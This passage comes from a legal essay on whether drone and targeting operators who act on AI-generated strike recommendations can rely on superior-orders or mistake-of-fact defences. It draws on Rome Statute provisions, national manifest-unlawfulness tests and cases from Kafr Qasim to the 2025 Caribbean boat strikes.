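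If a state passed a law requiring its soldiers to follow a machine's instructions, an operator in that state might well satisfy the duty-to-obey condition, since Article 33 also covers orders from a government. But the order would come from the government, and the machine would only deliver it, like a radio. The answer to Grimal and Pollard's question about orders from machines therefore depends on whether some person or institution is giving the order through the machine.

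### Variants D and E

In variant D, the system nominates the building and a commander orders the operator to strike it. The operator has an order from a superior and, in practically any army, a duty to obey that superior. This is true even though the commander relied entirely on the software, just as it would be if the commander had relied on an informer or a hunch. Because the operator carries out the strike, even a narrow reading of "commit" would not exclude them.

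Yet the operator in variant D probably does not need Article 33, because they think they are attacking a weapons store. Vallini discusses a pilot who bombs what a superior has described as a missile depot, when only civilians live there. This is an ordinary mistake of fact, and the order matters only as evidence that the pilot made that mistake. Article 33 would matter if the operator knew about the families but believed the order was lawful, for instance because the commander had said that the expected harm was proportionate.

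In variant E, nobody gives an order about this building, but a standing order tells operators to approve everything that scores above 0.9. That order seems to demand this strike, although a prosecutor might argue that no superior did. Commanders often give orders that depend on later events. For example, a guard ordered to search every lorry that arrives at a checkpoint is obeying that order when he searches a particular lorry. Here the commander's order applies to anyone serving as an operator, and the score determines when they must act on it. The operator can therefore meet the duty-to-obey condition.

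Whether the operator was under orders depends on the exact wording of the standing order. If the building had scored 0.88, the order would not have applied, and the operator would have had only a recommendation. The same could be true if operators had to approve high scores "unless there is reason for doubt", since the order would then leave any doubtful case to their judgement. So the operator's claim to have been under orders is strongest when the order leaves the least to their judgement. An order to approve targets without checking them would still count as an order, but it conflicts with the duty to verify targets, so it may well be unlawful, perhaps manifestly so.

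The operator in variant E has another problem if someone else launches the weapon. The statute's definition of committing a crime includes doing so jointly with others or through another person, so an operator with the final say might meet it. But if a court treated the approval only as assistance, then under the remarks in Al Hassan the operator would lose a defence that the pilot could still use. This is hard to justify, since both would have followed orders and the operator might have known no more than the pilot.

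### Forms, quotas and taskings

Superiors can also pressure operators without ordering them to accept anything. Suppose operators can accept a recommendation with one click but must justify every rejection in writing. They can obey the order to write a justification and still reject the recommended strike. Even if the paperwork takes longer than the two minutes they have to decide, it only makes rejection inconvenient.

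It would be different if the commander sent back every justification and told the operator to reconsider, or started disciplinary proceedings against people who kept rejecting targets. The judges in Al Hassan accepted that a demand can be implied, and operators could reasonably take this behaviour as a demand to approve. Even if the official manual allowed them to reject targets, a commander can give an order that contradicts it. However, an operator who knew about that rule would find it harder to claim not to have known that the order was unlawful.

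The effect of a quota depends on how many targets the system proposes. Suppose a commander orders a cell to approve 40 targets per shift. If the system proposes 100, the operators can reject 60 and still meet the quota, so they have no duty to approve any particular one. If it proposes only 40, they have to approve them all, and the quota has the same effect as the standing order in variant E. If it proposes 50, they can reject ten before they have to approve all the rest. An operator who approved the building with the displaced families near the start of that shift could hardly say that the quota required it.

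The commander might reply that the quota meant 40 lawful targets and that the operators should have said so if they could not find enough. Australian doctrine, which Grimal and Pollard quote, tells soldiers to ask for clarification when an order is ambiguous and to follow the law of armed conflict if they cannot get clarification. An operator who met the quota by approving doubtful targets without asking would have a weak case.

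Some quotas are not orders. A superior may favor officers who approve many targets by giving them better appraisals. An operator who falls short may lose a promotion but has not disobeyed anyone. This pressure would not amount to duress either. Armed Groups and International Law's *Al Hassan Symposium* (2025) explains that duress under the Rome Statute requires an imminent threat of death or serious bodily harm.

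An army could therefore use appraisals and paperwork to get almost the same results as an order, while leaving its operators without the defence an order might have given them. This may seem unfair to the operators, but Vallini's reasoning suggests that those who can lawfully refuse have a freedom that soldiers under orders lack, and that a court can expect them to use it even if doing so harms their careers. This argument is more convincing if the operators know they can refuse and have enough time to do so.

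A recommendation may turn into an order as it passes down the chain of command. An analyst accepts the system's target nomination, a commander approves it, and a drone crew receives a tasking that specifies the target, the weapon and the time. The crew cannot tell how carefully the commander reviewed the evidence, but either way they have an order from a superior. The commander had only a recommendation, unless someone more senior had ordered the strike. Article 33 might then be available to the crew but not to the people who had a chance to assess the output.

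Software could also send the tasking without anyone approving that particular strike. If a commander had set it up to do this for every score above 0.9, the crew would be in much the same position as the operator in variant E. But if the message came from a fault or a hacker's intrusion, no superior would have ordered anything, although the crew would see the same screen. Article 33 refers to an actual order and does not specify whether a sincere belief in one is enough. The rule on mistakes of fact would not cover that belief, because it applies only to mistakes that negate the mental element, and the existence of an order is not part of the crime. Grimal and Pollard want their machines to authenticate every order before doing anything else, especially when it arrives as computer code, and a human crew that takes its taskings from software needs to do the same.

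## Manifest unlawfulness and what an operator can see

An operator who received an order from a superior, as in variants D and E, still has no defence under Article 33 if the order was manifestly unlawful. The Rome Statute does not define "manifestly unlawful". National courts and legislatures have had to decide whose understanding counts and how plain the illegality must be, and their answers differ enough to change the outcome of some cases.

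### National tests

The best-known test comes from Israel. On 29 October 1956, as the Suez war began, Israeli border police brought forward a curfew on Arab villages near the Jordanian border to 5 p.m. Many residents of one village, Kafr Qasim, were away at work and did not know about the change. Major Shmuel Melinki, the battalion commander, had told his officers to shoot anyone outside after that time, and police killed nearly fifty villagers on their way home. In most of the other villages, officers under the same orders let late workers return.

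A military court convicted Melinki and seven others. It wrote that the illegality of a manifestly unlawful order should fly over it like a black flag, as a warning. The illegality must appear from the order itself, "piercing the eye and revolting the heart" of anyone who is not blind or corrupt. Illegality that only a lawyer could detect is not enough. The order must therefore be obviously and gravely wrong to any decent person. Maogoto quotes a passage from the same case about discipline that rests on "total and unqualified obedience", which may explain why the court set such a high threshold.

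Under American law, a soldier who obeys an unlawful order can be held responsible if an ordinary person would have known that it was unlawful. In March 1968 soldiers under Lieutenant William Calley killed villagers at My Lai in South Vietnam, and Calley said that his captain had ordered it. The judge told the jury to decide first whether Calley actually knew that the order was unlawful. If he did not, they had to decide whether "a man of ordinary sense and understanding" would have known it under the circumstances. *Fulfilment of duty and unlawful orders*, by the Italian military prosecutor Luca Sergio (2026), reproduces the instruction, which adds that this second question does not concern how Calley himself saw the order.

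The jury convicted Calley of murdering 22 people. On appeal, his lawyers argued that the ordinary-person test was too demanding and that the judge should have asked about a soldier of the "commonest understanding" instead. The majority of the appeal court did not choose between the two tests, because it thought even the most ignorant soldier in Vietnam would have known that he could not kill these people. Just Security's *Unlawful Orders and Killing Shipwrecked Boat Strike Survivors* explains that the current Manual for Courts-Martial still uses the ordinary-person test.

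The Canadian test comes from the case of Imre Finta, a captain in the Hungarian gendarmerie whom prosecutors accused of helping to deport more than 8,000 Jews from Szeged in 1944. A jury acquitted him, and in 1994 Canada's Supreme Court upheld the acquittal by four votes to three. The majority described a manifestly unlawful order as one that offends the conscience of every reasonable, right-thinking person and is obviously and flagrantly wrong. This resembles the black flag test, but the majority added that even such an order could excuse someone who had no moral choice but to obey. It also held that the jury could consider that Hungarian newspapers of the time had portrayed Jews as disloyal, which might have made the order seem lawful.

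Parliament ruled out that last argument in 2000 by making the source of the subordinate's belief relevant too. Under Canada's war crimes statute, an accused cannot rely on a belief that an order was lawful if the belief came from information that encouraged inhumane acts against a civilian population or tried to justify them.

Australian military law is stricter with the subordinate in one respect. The Defence Force Discipline Act protects a person who obeyed an unlawful order only if they did not know, and "could not reasonably be expected to have known", that it was unlawful. The defence can therefore fail even when the illegality was not flagrant. Walker-Munro adds in *Autonomous systems, superior orders and manifest unlawfulness* that the person's rank, their experience and whether there was an emergency also matter, which brings the test close to the viewpoint of the actual accused.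 This provision covers offences against military discipline, while the Australian Criminal Code follows Article 33 for war crimes.

Suppose an operator's written instructions forbid strikes on a certain museum, and a commander orders a strike on it at night, when it is empty. An Australian court could well find that the operator should have known the order was unlawful. It would be harder to say that an order to damage an empty building revolts the heart.

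Italian law obliges soldiers to refuse an order if carrying it out would manifestly be a crime, and to inform their superiors as soon as possible. A crime is manifest if the average person could recognise it at once, without further enquiry. The leading example is the trial of Erich Priebke and Karl Hass, two SS officers, for the 1944 massacre of 335 people in the Ardeatine Caves near Rome. The courts pointed to the disproportionate number of victims and to how the Germans had selected and killed them. Crimes far less grave can also be manifest, and Sergio reports that Italian courts have found this of orders to write false reports about incidents on duty.

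If an Italian soldier thinks an order breaks the rules but it is not manifestly criminal, the soldier must object and give reasons, and then carry it out if the superior confirms it. The soldier can therefore raise a doubt without refusing the order. A system that offers only "accept" and "reject" gives its operator no equivalent option.

The Dutch statute on international crimes comes closest to a test based on what the accused believed. The text on the University of Nottingham's *Manifestly unlawful order* page excuses a subordinate who believed in good faith that the superior had given the order lawfully, if carrying it out fell within the subordinate's competence. As in the Rome Statute, orders to commit genocide or crimes against humanity always count as manifestly unlawful.

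### When the law itself is unclear

An order can be unlawful without being manifestly so if the rule it breaks is technical or unsettled. The generals in the High Command case were following such an order when they had prisoners of war build fortifications. The Hague rules of 1907 forbade giving prisoners work connected with the operations of the war, but lawyers could disagree about whether building defences away from the fighting counted. The judges thought a field commander could assume that higher legal authorities had settled the question, as long as the work did not take prisoners into dangerous areas.

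The same judges, however, considered Hitler's order to kill captured Soviet political officers criminal on its face, so a general who passed it on could not rely on lawyers in Berlin having approved it. A commander who received both orders would have had to recognise that the order to kill was a crime, but not to settle a disputed point about prisoners' labour.

The legal adviser to the court in the Peleus trial drew a similar distinction in explaining the law on superior orders. He said no sailor carries a library of international law or has immediate access to a professor. If the case had required careful legal study, he said, it might have been unfair to blame the subordinates. But he thought it was obvious to "the most rudimentary intelligence" that killing helpless survivors in the water was unlawful. The current American manual likewise says that subordinates need not screen their orders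 "for questionable points of legality".

An order can be clearly unlawful even when the state has approved it. East German law allowed border guards to shoot people escaping over the Berlin Wall, and guards who were later tried argued that they had obeyed both the law and their superiors. Sergio reports that the courts rejected this defence because the orders clearly violated the basic prohibition on killing.

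Proportionality is more like the prisoners' labour than the shootings at the Wall, at least in ordinary cases. Two careful lawyers given the same target and expected harm can disagree about whether the harm is excessive. An order that narrowly breaks the rule is unlawful but not manifestly so. The unlawfulness is manifest only when the harm is far out of proportion to anything the attacker could gain.

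### Crimes that look normal

The criminologist Alette Smeulers doubts that obviousness is a fair test even for the worst crimes. In *Why Serious International Crimes Might Not Seem 'Manifestly Unlawful' to Low-level Perpetrators* (2019), Smeulers uses social psychology to explain how people at the bottom of a violent organisation can come to see its crimes as normal or even right. Their government tells them that the victims are a threat, and they see their superiors and comrades taking part. Everyone they trust tells them it is their duty to do what an outsider would at once recognise as a crime.

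The usual reply is that the test sets a minimum the law requires of every soldier, and does not try to describe what goes on in a perpetrator's mind. Sergio reports that the first draft of the Italian rule denied the defence only to subordinates who realised they were committing a crime. The drafters then chose a more objective wording, because a test of what the subordinate had perceived would have largely defeated the rule's purpose. Under such a test, the soldiers most thoroughly indoctrinated by their organisation would have had the best defence.

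This reply is persuasive about what the law may demand, but less so about blame. An excuse is meant for people who could not fairly have been expected to act otherwise, and Smeulers gives reasons to think some perpetrators fit this description. Takemura notes that many supporters of the manifest illegality test see it as a way to establish what the accused actually knew. On that view, evidence that a soldier sincerely saw nothing wrong ought to count.

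Kafr Qasim suggests that the psychological argument may have limits. The officers who let the workers home belonged to the same force, had the same orders and lived in the same society as those who opened fire. Their conduct does not prove that the killers recognised the crime, but it makes it hard to claim that nobody in the killers' position could have recognised it.

A wrong may start to look normal to an operator even without propaganda. If every building appears in the same box with the same kind of label, and the operator never sees what was inside the building, the hundredth approval feels much like the first. A court applying the American or Italian test would still ask what an ordinary person would have recognised.

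### The second strike of September 2025

On 2 September 2025, American forces fired at a speedboat in the Caribbean because they suspected the 11 people on board of smuggling drugs. Two men survived and climbed onto the overturned hull. Admiral Frank Bradley then ordered a second strike, which killed them. Just Security's *The Law on Targeting Shipwrecked Drug Traffickers* puts the interval between the strikes at 41 minutes, while The Intercept's *U.S. Military Killed Boat Strike Survivors for Not Surrendering Correctly* (2025) puts it at about 45.

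The Pentagon's Law of War Manual tells subordinates to refuse clearly illegal orders, such as an order to fire on the shipwrecked. Yet Bradley did not act in haste or without a lawyer. A lawmaker who attended a classified briefing told The Intercept that, by Bradley's account, his legal adviser had called the second strike lawful and nobody in the room had objected beforehand. The adviser has not given a public account, so it is unclear what the advice was.

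Accounts also differ on what Bradley's superiors had ordered. The Washington Post reported that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had given a spoken order to kill everybody on board. According to PBS, the White House denied that Hegseth had said to leave no survivors and maintained that Bradley had acted within his authority. Senator Tom Cotton, who heads the Intelligence Committee, said that Bradley had denied receiving such an order. But Adam Smith, the senior Democrat on the House Armed Services Committee, said the order was to destroy the drugs and kill the 11 people on the boat. The wording matters because an order to leave no survivors is a war crime whatever happens afterwards, while a person told to sink a boat cannot tell from the order alone that anyone will fire on people in the water.

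The administration defended the second strike mainly by describing it as an attack on the wreck, which it said was still afloat and held cocaine. It described the men's deaths as incidental. Bradley also argued that the men might have drifted to safety or been rescued and gone back to trafficking. An official familiar with his thinking said that he had not seen their waving as a "two-arm surrender".

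These arguments are weak even if the United States was at war with the cartels, which Just Security and many other legal commentators deny. Shipwrecked people are protected if they are in peril and refrain from hostile acts, whether or not they surrender. The two men, who had no weapons or working boat, met both conditions. Almost any shipwrecked person might be rescued and return to the fight, so an exception for that possibility would remove almost all of the rule's protection. If the cocaine was a lawful target, American forces could have dropped the men a raft before destroying the drugs.

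If there was no armed conflict, the killings were not war crimes. Just Security's backgrounder argues that they were instead murder and extrajudicial killing, and that the duty to refuse a clearly illegal order still applied. Russell (2026), in *Command and Consequence*, similarly argues that executive orders cannot override the limits that American statutes place on lethal force at sea.

Those who defended the strike disputed whether forces had fired on the shipwrecked. None argued that forces may do so. Even a clear rule can fail to prevent an attack it forbids if the people applying it have a different description of the facts, and targeting systems are built to supply such descriptions. If software had labelled the wreck "vessel afloat, cargo on board", the operator would have seen the administration's version of events on the screen.

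In later strikes, American forces rescued two survivors and asked the Mexican navy to search for another. One official told The Intercept that this proved they knew the September strike had been wrong. It is some evidence of that, but they could also have changed their practice because of advice or criticism that came after the September strike.

The people who carry out such strikes may know much less than the admiral did. Wes Bryant, a former Air Force special operator, told Campbell (2026, *UN report says drug boat strikes are war crimes*) that a door gunner may know only that the target is some kind of drug trafficker. Bryant also said that anyone involved in targeting can object. But refusing an order that the military considers lawful can bring immediate punishment and end a career. Just Security's *How to Choose Which Military Members to Hold Accountable* argues that everyone in the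 chain of command had a duty to refuse, but that prosecutors should charge only commanders and others in authority. Under this proposal, prosecutors would choose not to charge a junior gunner, who would still have no legal excuse.

No trial has tested any of this. The Republican chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee said he had seen "no evidence of war crimes", and his counterpart in the House declined to investigate further, according to NOTUS. Saul (2026), the United Nations expert on counter-terrorism and human rights, reached the opposite conclusion about the whole campaign in *Killing "narco-terrorists" at sea*. He counted 223 deaths in attacks on 68 vessels in a year and called them serial extrajudicial killings with no justification in international law. He thought they might also be crimes against humanity. If they are, a court applying Article 33 would have to treat even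 the orders for the first strikes on each boat as manifestly unlawful. The campaign continues, and Ceder (2026) reports in *US kills 6 in alleged drug boat strike as legal concerns persist* that a strike on 30 November 2026 killed six people.

### What can make the illegality visible

An order to shoot people in lifeboats describes a crime, whereas a recommendation to strike a weapons store describes a lawful attack, even if the description is false. In variant A, the label, the score and everything else available to the operator are consistent with a lawful target. The strike is not manifestly unlawful under any of the national tests, because neither an ordinary person nor a lawyer at the same console could have seen anything wrong with it.

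Other outputs, or the images that come with them, can give the operator a warning:

- A protected emblem, such as a red cross or red crescent on a roof. Soldiers learn early in their training that it marks medical services. A hospital can lose its protection if the enemy uses it to commit harmful acts, but normally only after a warning has gone unheeded. An operator who sees the emblem and knows of no such warning has an obvious reason to stop.

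- Children in view, or signs of daily life such as washing lines or a queue for water. These show that the strike would endanger civilians and may also mean that the label is wrong.

- A stated casualty figure. If the screen predicts 60 civilian deaths for the sake of a few rifles, nobody needs legal training to see that this is excessive. In variant F, the operator sees only that the harm is within the legal limit. If the software had shown the number, the illegality might have been obvious.

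- A target category that is itself unlawful. If the label says "relative of a fighter" or "journalist" and gives no other reason for the attack, it may be entirely accurate and the strike still a crime. Of all these signs, this is the most like the order at Kafr Qasim.

- A run of known errors. An operator who has learned that six of the last ten "weapons stores" were homes has good reason to distrust the next label. But nothing about the next building need look wrong, and a newcomer at the same console would have no warning. Whether this counts depends on whether the court includes what the operator had learned among the circumstances. The Australian test, which takes account of experience, does this most easily.

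What an operator can see also depends on the equipment. A child who is unmistakable in daytime video may be only a few bright pixels in a thermal image. The American test is what an ordinary person would have known "under the circumstances", so a court would have to look at the image the operator had, at the same size and for the same length of time.

What an operator can see may show that an attack is a crime or that the system has made a mistake. An act is manifestly unlawful if it would plainly be a crime on the facts as the operator understands them. Bombing a family because one of its members is a fighter is manifestly unlawful even if the system has made no error. A factual error is manifest if anyone looking at the evidence could see it, such as when the system labels an empty football pitch an ammunition bunker. An operator who accepts that label has made a foolish mistake, but is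 trying to destroy a bunker, which is lawful.

Under Article 33, an operator who was bound to obey loses the defence if they knew the order was unlawful or if it was manifestly unlawful. The article has no separate condition about obvious factual errors, although lawmakers could add one. If courts simply applied the manifest unlawfulness test to recommendations, it would catch very few bad approvals, because most false labels describe targets that would be lawful if the label were true. For instance, it would not catch the operator in variant B, because although the date of the imagery was on the second screen, an old picture of a supposed weapons store does not make the strike look like a crime.

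Walker-Munro comes closer to dealing with this problem. He argues that the duty to disobey requires military personnel to recognise that an order based on an autonomous system may be unlawful and to be willing to question it. They must be able to take reasonable steps to check the system's output, and its past reliability does not guarantee that it is right this time. On this approach, an operator could be at fault for a factual error they should have noticed, even though the order looked lawful.

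In variant C, the children in the courtyard suggest that the building is a home or a shelter, so the label may be wrong. Even if the label is right, their presence could be evidence of a crime, because the operator now knows that the strike will probably kill children. That alone does not make the strike manifestly unlawful. The law allows some incidental harm to civilians, and a large store of rockets about to be fired could justify more of it than a few crates of ammunition.

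However, nothing in the case suggests such urgency. If the weapons would still be there once the children had gone inside or left, the operator would lose little by waiting and checking. An ordinary person and most courts would probably recognise that firing at once was wrong. The operator could not defend it by pointing to the score of 0.91, which covers only what the building contains and not who is standing in front of it.

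## Mistakes of fact and law caused by a recommendation

An operator misled by a false label has usually made a mistake of fact, whereas the superior-orders defence in Article 33 excuses a mistake of law. The ordinary rules on mistakes of fact will therefore usually decide the case, and the operator should seldom need a defence like Article 33.

The strength of this argument depends on the charge, because a careless mistake can defeat a charge that requires intent but not one that punishes carelessness. The argument is also harder to make when the software's output includes a legal conclusion, as in variant F.

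### What the operator must have known

Article 30 of the Rome Statute (reproduced by Public.Law) defines the intent and knowledge ordinarily required for crimes within the International Criminal Court's jurisdiction. People intend their conduct if they mean to engage in it, and they intend a consequence if they mean to cause it or are aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". Knowledge means being aware that a circumstance exists, or that a consequence will follow if events take their normal course.

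Under Article 32, a mistake of fact excludes responsibility only if it negates the mental element. During the negotiations, some participants doubted that the statute needed this rule, because a prosecution that must prove the accused knew something already fails if the accused believed the opposite.

The obvious charge in the hypothetical case is intentionally directing an attack against civilians. Prosecutors would have to prove that the operator directed an attack, that its object was civilians not taking a direct part in hostilities, and that the operator intended civilians to be its object. Attacking civilian objects, such as homes, is a separate crime with similar elements.

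In *Exploring the Impact of Automation Bias and Complacency on Individual Criminal Responsibility* (2023), Antonio Coco applies these elements to an armed drone that mistakes a civilian car for a military vehicle. The operator either authorises the attack or has a chance to stop it and does not. Coco thinks that even if a court accepts that the operator "directed" the attack, an operator who missed the machine's error probably did not know the target was civilian, and so did not intend to attack civilians.

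Judges can infer intent from the circumstances. In its judgments on the Congolese militia leaders Germain Katanga and Bosco Ntaganda, the Court treated the indiscriminate nature of an attack as evidence that civilians were its object. But the accused must at least have known that civilians were in the area under attack.

Some mistakes do not help the accused. If an operator wants to kill a journalist and the software mistakes a different journalist for that person, the operator still intended to attack a civilian.

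Prosecutors could also charge the operator with launching a clearly disproportionate attack, which is a crime even if the target is a military objective. The incidental harm must be clearly excessive, and the attacker must know this. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, by contrast, prohibits attacks that cause merely "excessive" harm, according to the legal journal JUSTICE (2025). A strike can therefore break the rule on proportionality without being a crime under the Rome Statute.

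The Elements of Crimes, which the Court uses to interpret the statute, also make it harder to convict someone of launching a disproportionate attack. When a crime's definition includes a value judgement, such as "inhumane" or "severe", the accused normally need not have made that judgement personally, so a torturer cannot escape conviction by saying that the pain did not seem severe. For disproportionate attacks, however, footnote 37 requires the attacker to have actually judged the harm to be clearly excessive. Coco thinks that an operator affected by automation bias will probably not have made this judgement.

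### Doubts and error rates

Operators may be unsure whether a label is right. In the 2009 case of the Congolese politician Jean-Pierre Bemba, judges of the International Criminal Court held that to be aware of a consequence, a person must be almost certain it will occur. They excluded dolus eventualis, in which a person foresees that a result may occur, does not want it, and acts anyway.

An operator can therefore have serious doubts and still lack the knowledge that Article 30 requires. In the earlier example of 10,000 buildings, only 90 of the 189 that the system flagged were weapons stores. An operator who knew only these figures about a flagged building should have thought the label slightly more likely to be wrong than right. That operator could hardly claim to have believed the label, so there would be no mistake of fact. But a 52% chance of error is well short of near-certainty, so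 the operator would not have known that the building was civilian either.

The calculation changes if the operator approves many strikes. Suppose that one label in ten is wrong, the operator knows this, and the errors are independent. The chance that 100 labels are all correct is 0.9 to the power of 100, or about one in 38,000. The operator can be practically certain that some of the 100 strikes will hit the wrong target, even though the risk in each strike is only 10%.

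*Modes of Liability for AI-Enabled Crimes in International Criminal Law* (Coco, 2026) reports a proposal that courts infer intent when the user of a system is "practically" or "virtually" certain of the unlawful result. A prosecutor might use this to argue that anyone who approves a long series of strikes with a known error rate intends the wrongful ones. But a trial usually concerns a particular strike, and the operator foresaw only a risk that it would be wrongful. The argument would apply better to a commander who set up the whole process than to an operator who reviewed one target at a time.

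Lawyers also disagree about how much users need to understand about their software. Some would expect them to know in detail how it works. Others think this is too demanding and would consider only what the user expected the system to do in a particular setting. The second view seems more realistic for a soldier at a console. If the operator knew that the developers had trained the system on pictures of open desert and that it regularly failed in cities, relying on it in a crowded district would seem much harder to excuse.

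Greipl (2023), in *Data-driven Learning Systems and the Commission of International Crimes*, explains why users of systems that learn from data will often lack the foresight that Article 30 requires. Such a system can be reliable but unpredictable, because it can usually perform its task even when people cannot anticipate exactly what it will do. Greipl is mainly concerned with people who use these systems to commit crimes deliberately, but an honest operator has the same difficulty, because knowing that the system is usually right is not enough to know when it will be wrong.

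### Honest but unreasonable mistakes

Article 32 does not require a mistake to be reasonable. Article 30 requires actual awareness, and an operator who believes a home is a weapons store is unaware of the truth, however foolish the belief. Coco takes this view, citing the international lawyers Kevin Jon Heller and Marko Milanovic. Coco also cites Marta Bo, who has written on autonomous weapons, as one of several scholars who think an operator misled by a machine could successfully claim mistake.

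On 22 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot missile battery misidentified a British military aircraft as an incoming missile. The operators had about a minute to decide. They trusted the system and shot the aircraft down, killing both crew members. Coco asks whether they would have been criminally responsible if the aircraft had been civilian. Their honest belief that they were shooting at a missile would probably have cleared them of a charge that required intent and knowledge, even if better-trained operators would have recognised the error.

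The operator must genuinely have held the mistaken belief, however, and judges are less likely to believe this if the mistake was unreasonable. Suppose an operator claims to have thought that an empty football pitch was an ammunition bunker. The mistake need not be reasonable, but judges might conclude that nobody with the operator's training could have made it and that the operator was lying. They could also look at whether the operator had enlarged the image, sent a worried message to a colleague, or rejected similar labels before.

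Research on automation bias could help the defence. If people often trust a machine despite contrary evidence in front of them, an operator's unlikely claim not to have noticed an error becomes more believable. The defence would only need to raise a reasonable doubt about whether the operator had noticed the error, without arguing that automation bias is itself an excuse.

### Rendulic and the burning of northern Norway

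Courts have long judged commanders by what they believed when they made their decisions. The best-known example is from the Hostages case, in which the tribunal acquitted the German general Lothar Rendulic on charges of destroying much of northern Norway. The United Nations War Crimes Commission's *The Hostages Trial* (1949) reproduces this part of the judgment.

Rendulic commanded the 20th Mountain Army in Lapland. In September 1944 Finland made peace with the Soviet Union and demanded that German troops leave within fourteen days, which was impossible because some of them had to travel about 1,000 kilometres over poor roads to the Norwegian border, under Soviet attack. The army lost about half its strength in October when Germany recalled the army's four best mountain divisions, and the cold and short days made it almost impossible to watch the enemy from the air. Rendulic's troops removed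 most of the population of Finnmark province and destroyed its housing, roads, bridges and ports to hinder a large Soviet pursuit, which never came.

The Hague Regulations allowed such destruction only if the war urgently required it. The judges did not decide whether the war had required it. They said they had to "judge the situation as it appeared to the defendant at the time", and found that Rendulic could honestly have concluded that the destruction was necessary. They held that he might have made an error of judgement, but that this was not a crime. The court convicted him of other crimes, committed in Yugoslavia.

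Rendulic's error was only partly factual, because he had to estimate what the Soviet forces would do and also decide how much destruction the danger justified. An operator who weighs the value of a weapons store against the lives of people nearby has to make both kinds of judgement.

The court was less lenient with commanders who had ignored information. One of them, Walter Kuntze, said he had never heard that German forces were putting Jews and Roma in concentration camps in the region he commanded. But his headquarters had received reports of it, and the judges wrote that a commander "cannot close his eyes to what is going on around him". They treated failing to read such reports as a breach of duty, which Kuntze could not use in his defence.

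This comes close to variant B, in which the operator never looks at the second screen, which shows that the imagery is three years old. However, the judges were dealing with generals who had to keep order in occupied territory and whose staff sent them reports for that purpose. They based their ruling on what a commander was obliged to know, whereas Article 30 depends on what the accused actually knew. At the International Criminal Court, the second screen could be evidence that the operator knew the imagery was old, but it would not count as knowledge if the operator had not looked at it.

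Historians now doubt that Rendulic made an honest mistake. Nobuo Hayashi's *Honest Errors, the Rendulic Rule, and Modern Combat Decision-Making* (Lieber Institute, 2023) summarises a book of new research on the case. The records suggest that Rendulic thought some destruction was necessary, but not the devastation of the whole area. Josef Terboven, the Nazi official who ran occupied Norway, proposed the wider devastation because he wanted to leave as little as possible for the returning Norwegian government. Hitler approved it on 28 October 1944, and Rendulic passed on the order the next day. At the trial, the prosecutors failed to press Rendulic on these political motives, and the judges accepted his account of the military situation.

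The book's contributors disagree about what the case established. According to a review in the ICRC's journal, *Honest Errors?* (2025), Yasmin Naqvi thinks the judges required Rendulic's belief to be reasonable as well as sincere, based on phrases such as "could honestly". Sean Watts finds the judges' legal reasoning thin but is still inclined to think the evidence they had justified the acquittal. Naqvi's reading has some support, because asking what someone could honestly conclude involves looking at the circumstances as well as the person's mind. But the judges wrote "honestly", which is not easily read as "reasonably". Hayashi quotes the judges' sentence once with "honestly" and once with "reasonably".

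Hayashi wants the Court to accept a mistake of fact only if a reasonable commander could have made it. He argues that this would deter the reckless use of bad information and better protect civilians. This would be a good reason to change Article 32, but the requirement is hard to find in the present text. Reasonableness already matters when a court decides whether an attack broke the law of war. A court could find a careless strike unlawful and still acquit the person who approved it, because that person lacked the mental element of the crime.

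### Recklessness, wilful blindness and negligence

Other courts have accepted less than intent. The ICRC's commentary on Additional Protocol I interprets the crime of wilfully attacking civilians to include reckless attacks. It describes a reckless person as someone who, "without being certain of a particular result, accepts the possibility of it happening", and excludes ordinary negligence. The Yugoslavia tribunal followed this interpretation in the case of Stanislav Galić, a Bosnian Serb general whose forces shelled and sniped at civilians in besieged Sarajevo.

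Under this standard, Coco writes, operators who had no reason to doubt the machine would still go free, but those who foresaw a possible error and had reason to be more cautious could be guilty. Automation bias may keep operators from noticing that the label might be wrong, and operators who never noticed that risk did not accept it. They could therefore still be acquitted, unless the law treats failing to notice an obvious risk as reckless.

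Prosecutors cannot assume that every court would follow *Galić*. In *Recklessness, Intent, and War Crimes*, Cox (2021) disputes that the tribunals' judgments show that recklessness is enough for war crimes in general, and questions the tribunals' role as a source of customary law.

Wilful blindness is closer to actual knowledge. A person is wilfully blind if they realise that something is very probably true and avoid confirming it so that they can deny knowing it. An operator would be wilfully blind if they strongly suspected that the second screen would show the label to be wrong and kept the screen closed for that reason. Tim McFarland, who has written about autonomous weapons and the law, proposes treating wilful blindness as knowledge under Article 30. According to Coco, no judgment of the Court had accepted this as of 2023. Even if one did, an operator might know in this sense that the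 building was civilian without intending civilians to be the object of the attack.

A person can be negligent without noticing the risk. English law requires only that they took an unjustifiable risk that a reasonable person would not have taken, while the American Model Penal Code, an influential draft for state legislatures, requires a "gross deviation" from a reasonable person's care. Automation bias may therefore be the reason for a conviction, since a reasonable operator may not have trusted the machine as much. Negligence is generally not enough for a war crime under international law, but Coco notes that states can set a lower standard in their own laws.

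American military law lies between these positions. Military prosecutors usually charge American soldiers with ordinary offences, such as murder or manslaughter. Meier and Hill, in *Targeting, the Law of War, and the Uniform Code of Military Justice*, explain that allegations of civilian deaths in combat require an investigation, which can recommend whether to hold individual soldiers accountable. Under the Manual for Courts-Martial, an honest mistake is enough for a defence if it concerns an element of the offence that requires premeditation, specific intent, wilfulness or knowledge of a particular fact, but it must also be reasonable if the element requires only general intent. An operator whose belief was honest but careless might therefore have a defence to premeditated murder and still be guilty of a lesser crime.

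The table applies these standards to variants A, B and C. It assumes that the operator's account is true and that the court has jurisdiction over a crime to which the standard applies.

| Standard | A: nothing reveals the error | B: the operator does not look at the date of the imagery | C: children are visible on the live feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent and knowledge (Rome Statute) | Not guilty | Not guilty | Not guilty of attacking civilians if the operator believed the label; guilty of a disproportionate attack only if they judged the expected harm clearly excessive |
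| Recklessness (*Galić*) | Not guilty | Guilty only if they suspected that the label might be wrong | Guilty if the children made them doubt the label and they went ahead |
| Wilful blindness treated as knowledge | Not guilty | Could count as knowledge if they avoided the screen so as not to find out; intent may still be missing | Could count as knowledge if they realised that the building was probably a shelter and chose not to check |
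| Negligence | Not guilty | Probably guilty if a reasonable operator would have checked the date within two minutes | Probably guilty |
| American rule, where the mistake must be reasonable | Mistake is a defence | Defence probably fails if they had time to check and training to do so | Defence probably fails |

The operator in variant A would not be guilty under any standard in the table, and so does not need a new defence based on superior orders. In variant B, an excuse for following the machine would add nothing at the International Criminal Court, because the operator's honest mistake is already enough to avoid conviction. The excuse would matter under a negligence standard, but it would excuse the carelessness the law was meant to punish. A court could instead consider the recommendation when deciding what a reasonable operator would have done. For example, failing to look at the second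 screen would be less blameworthy if the army had trained its operators to treat it as optional.

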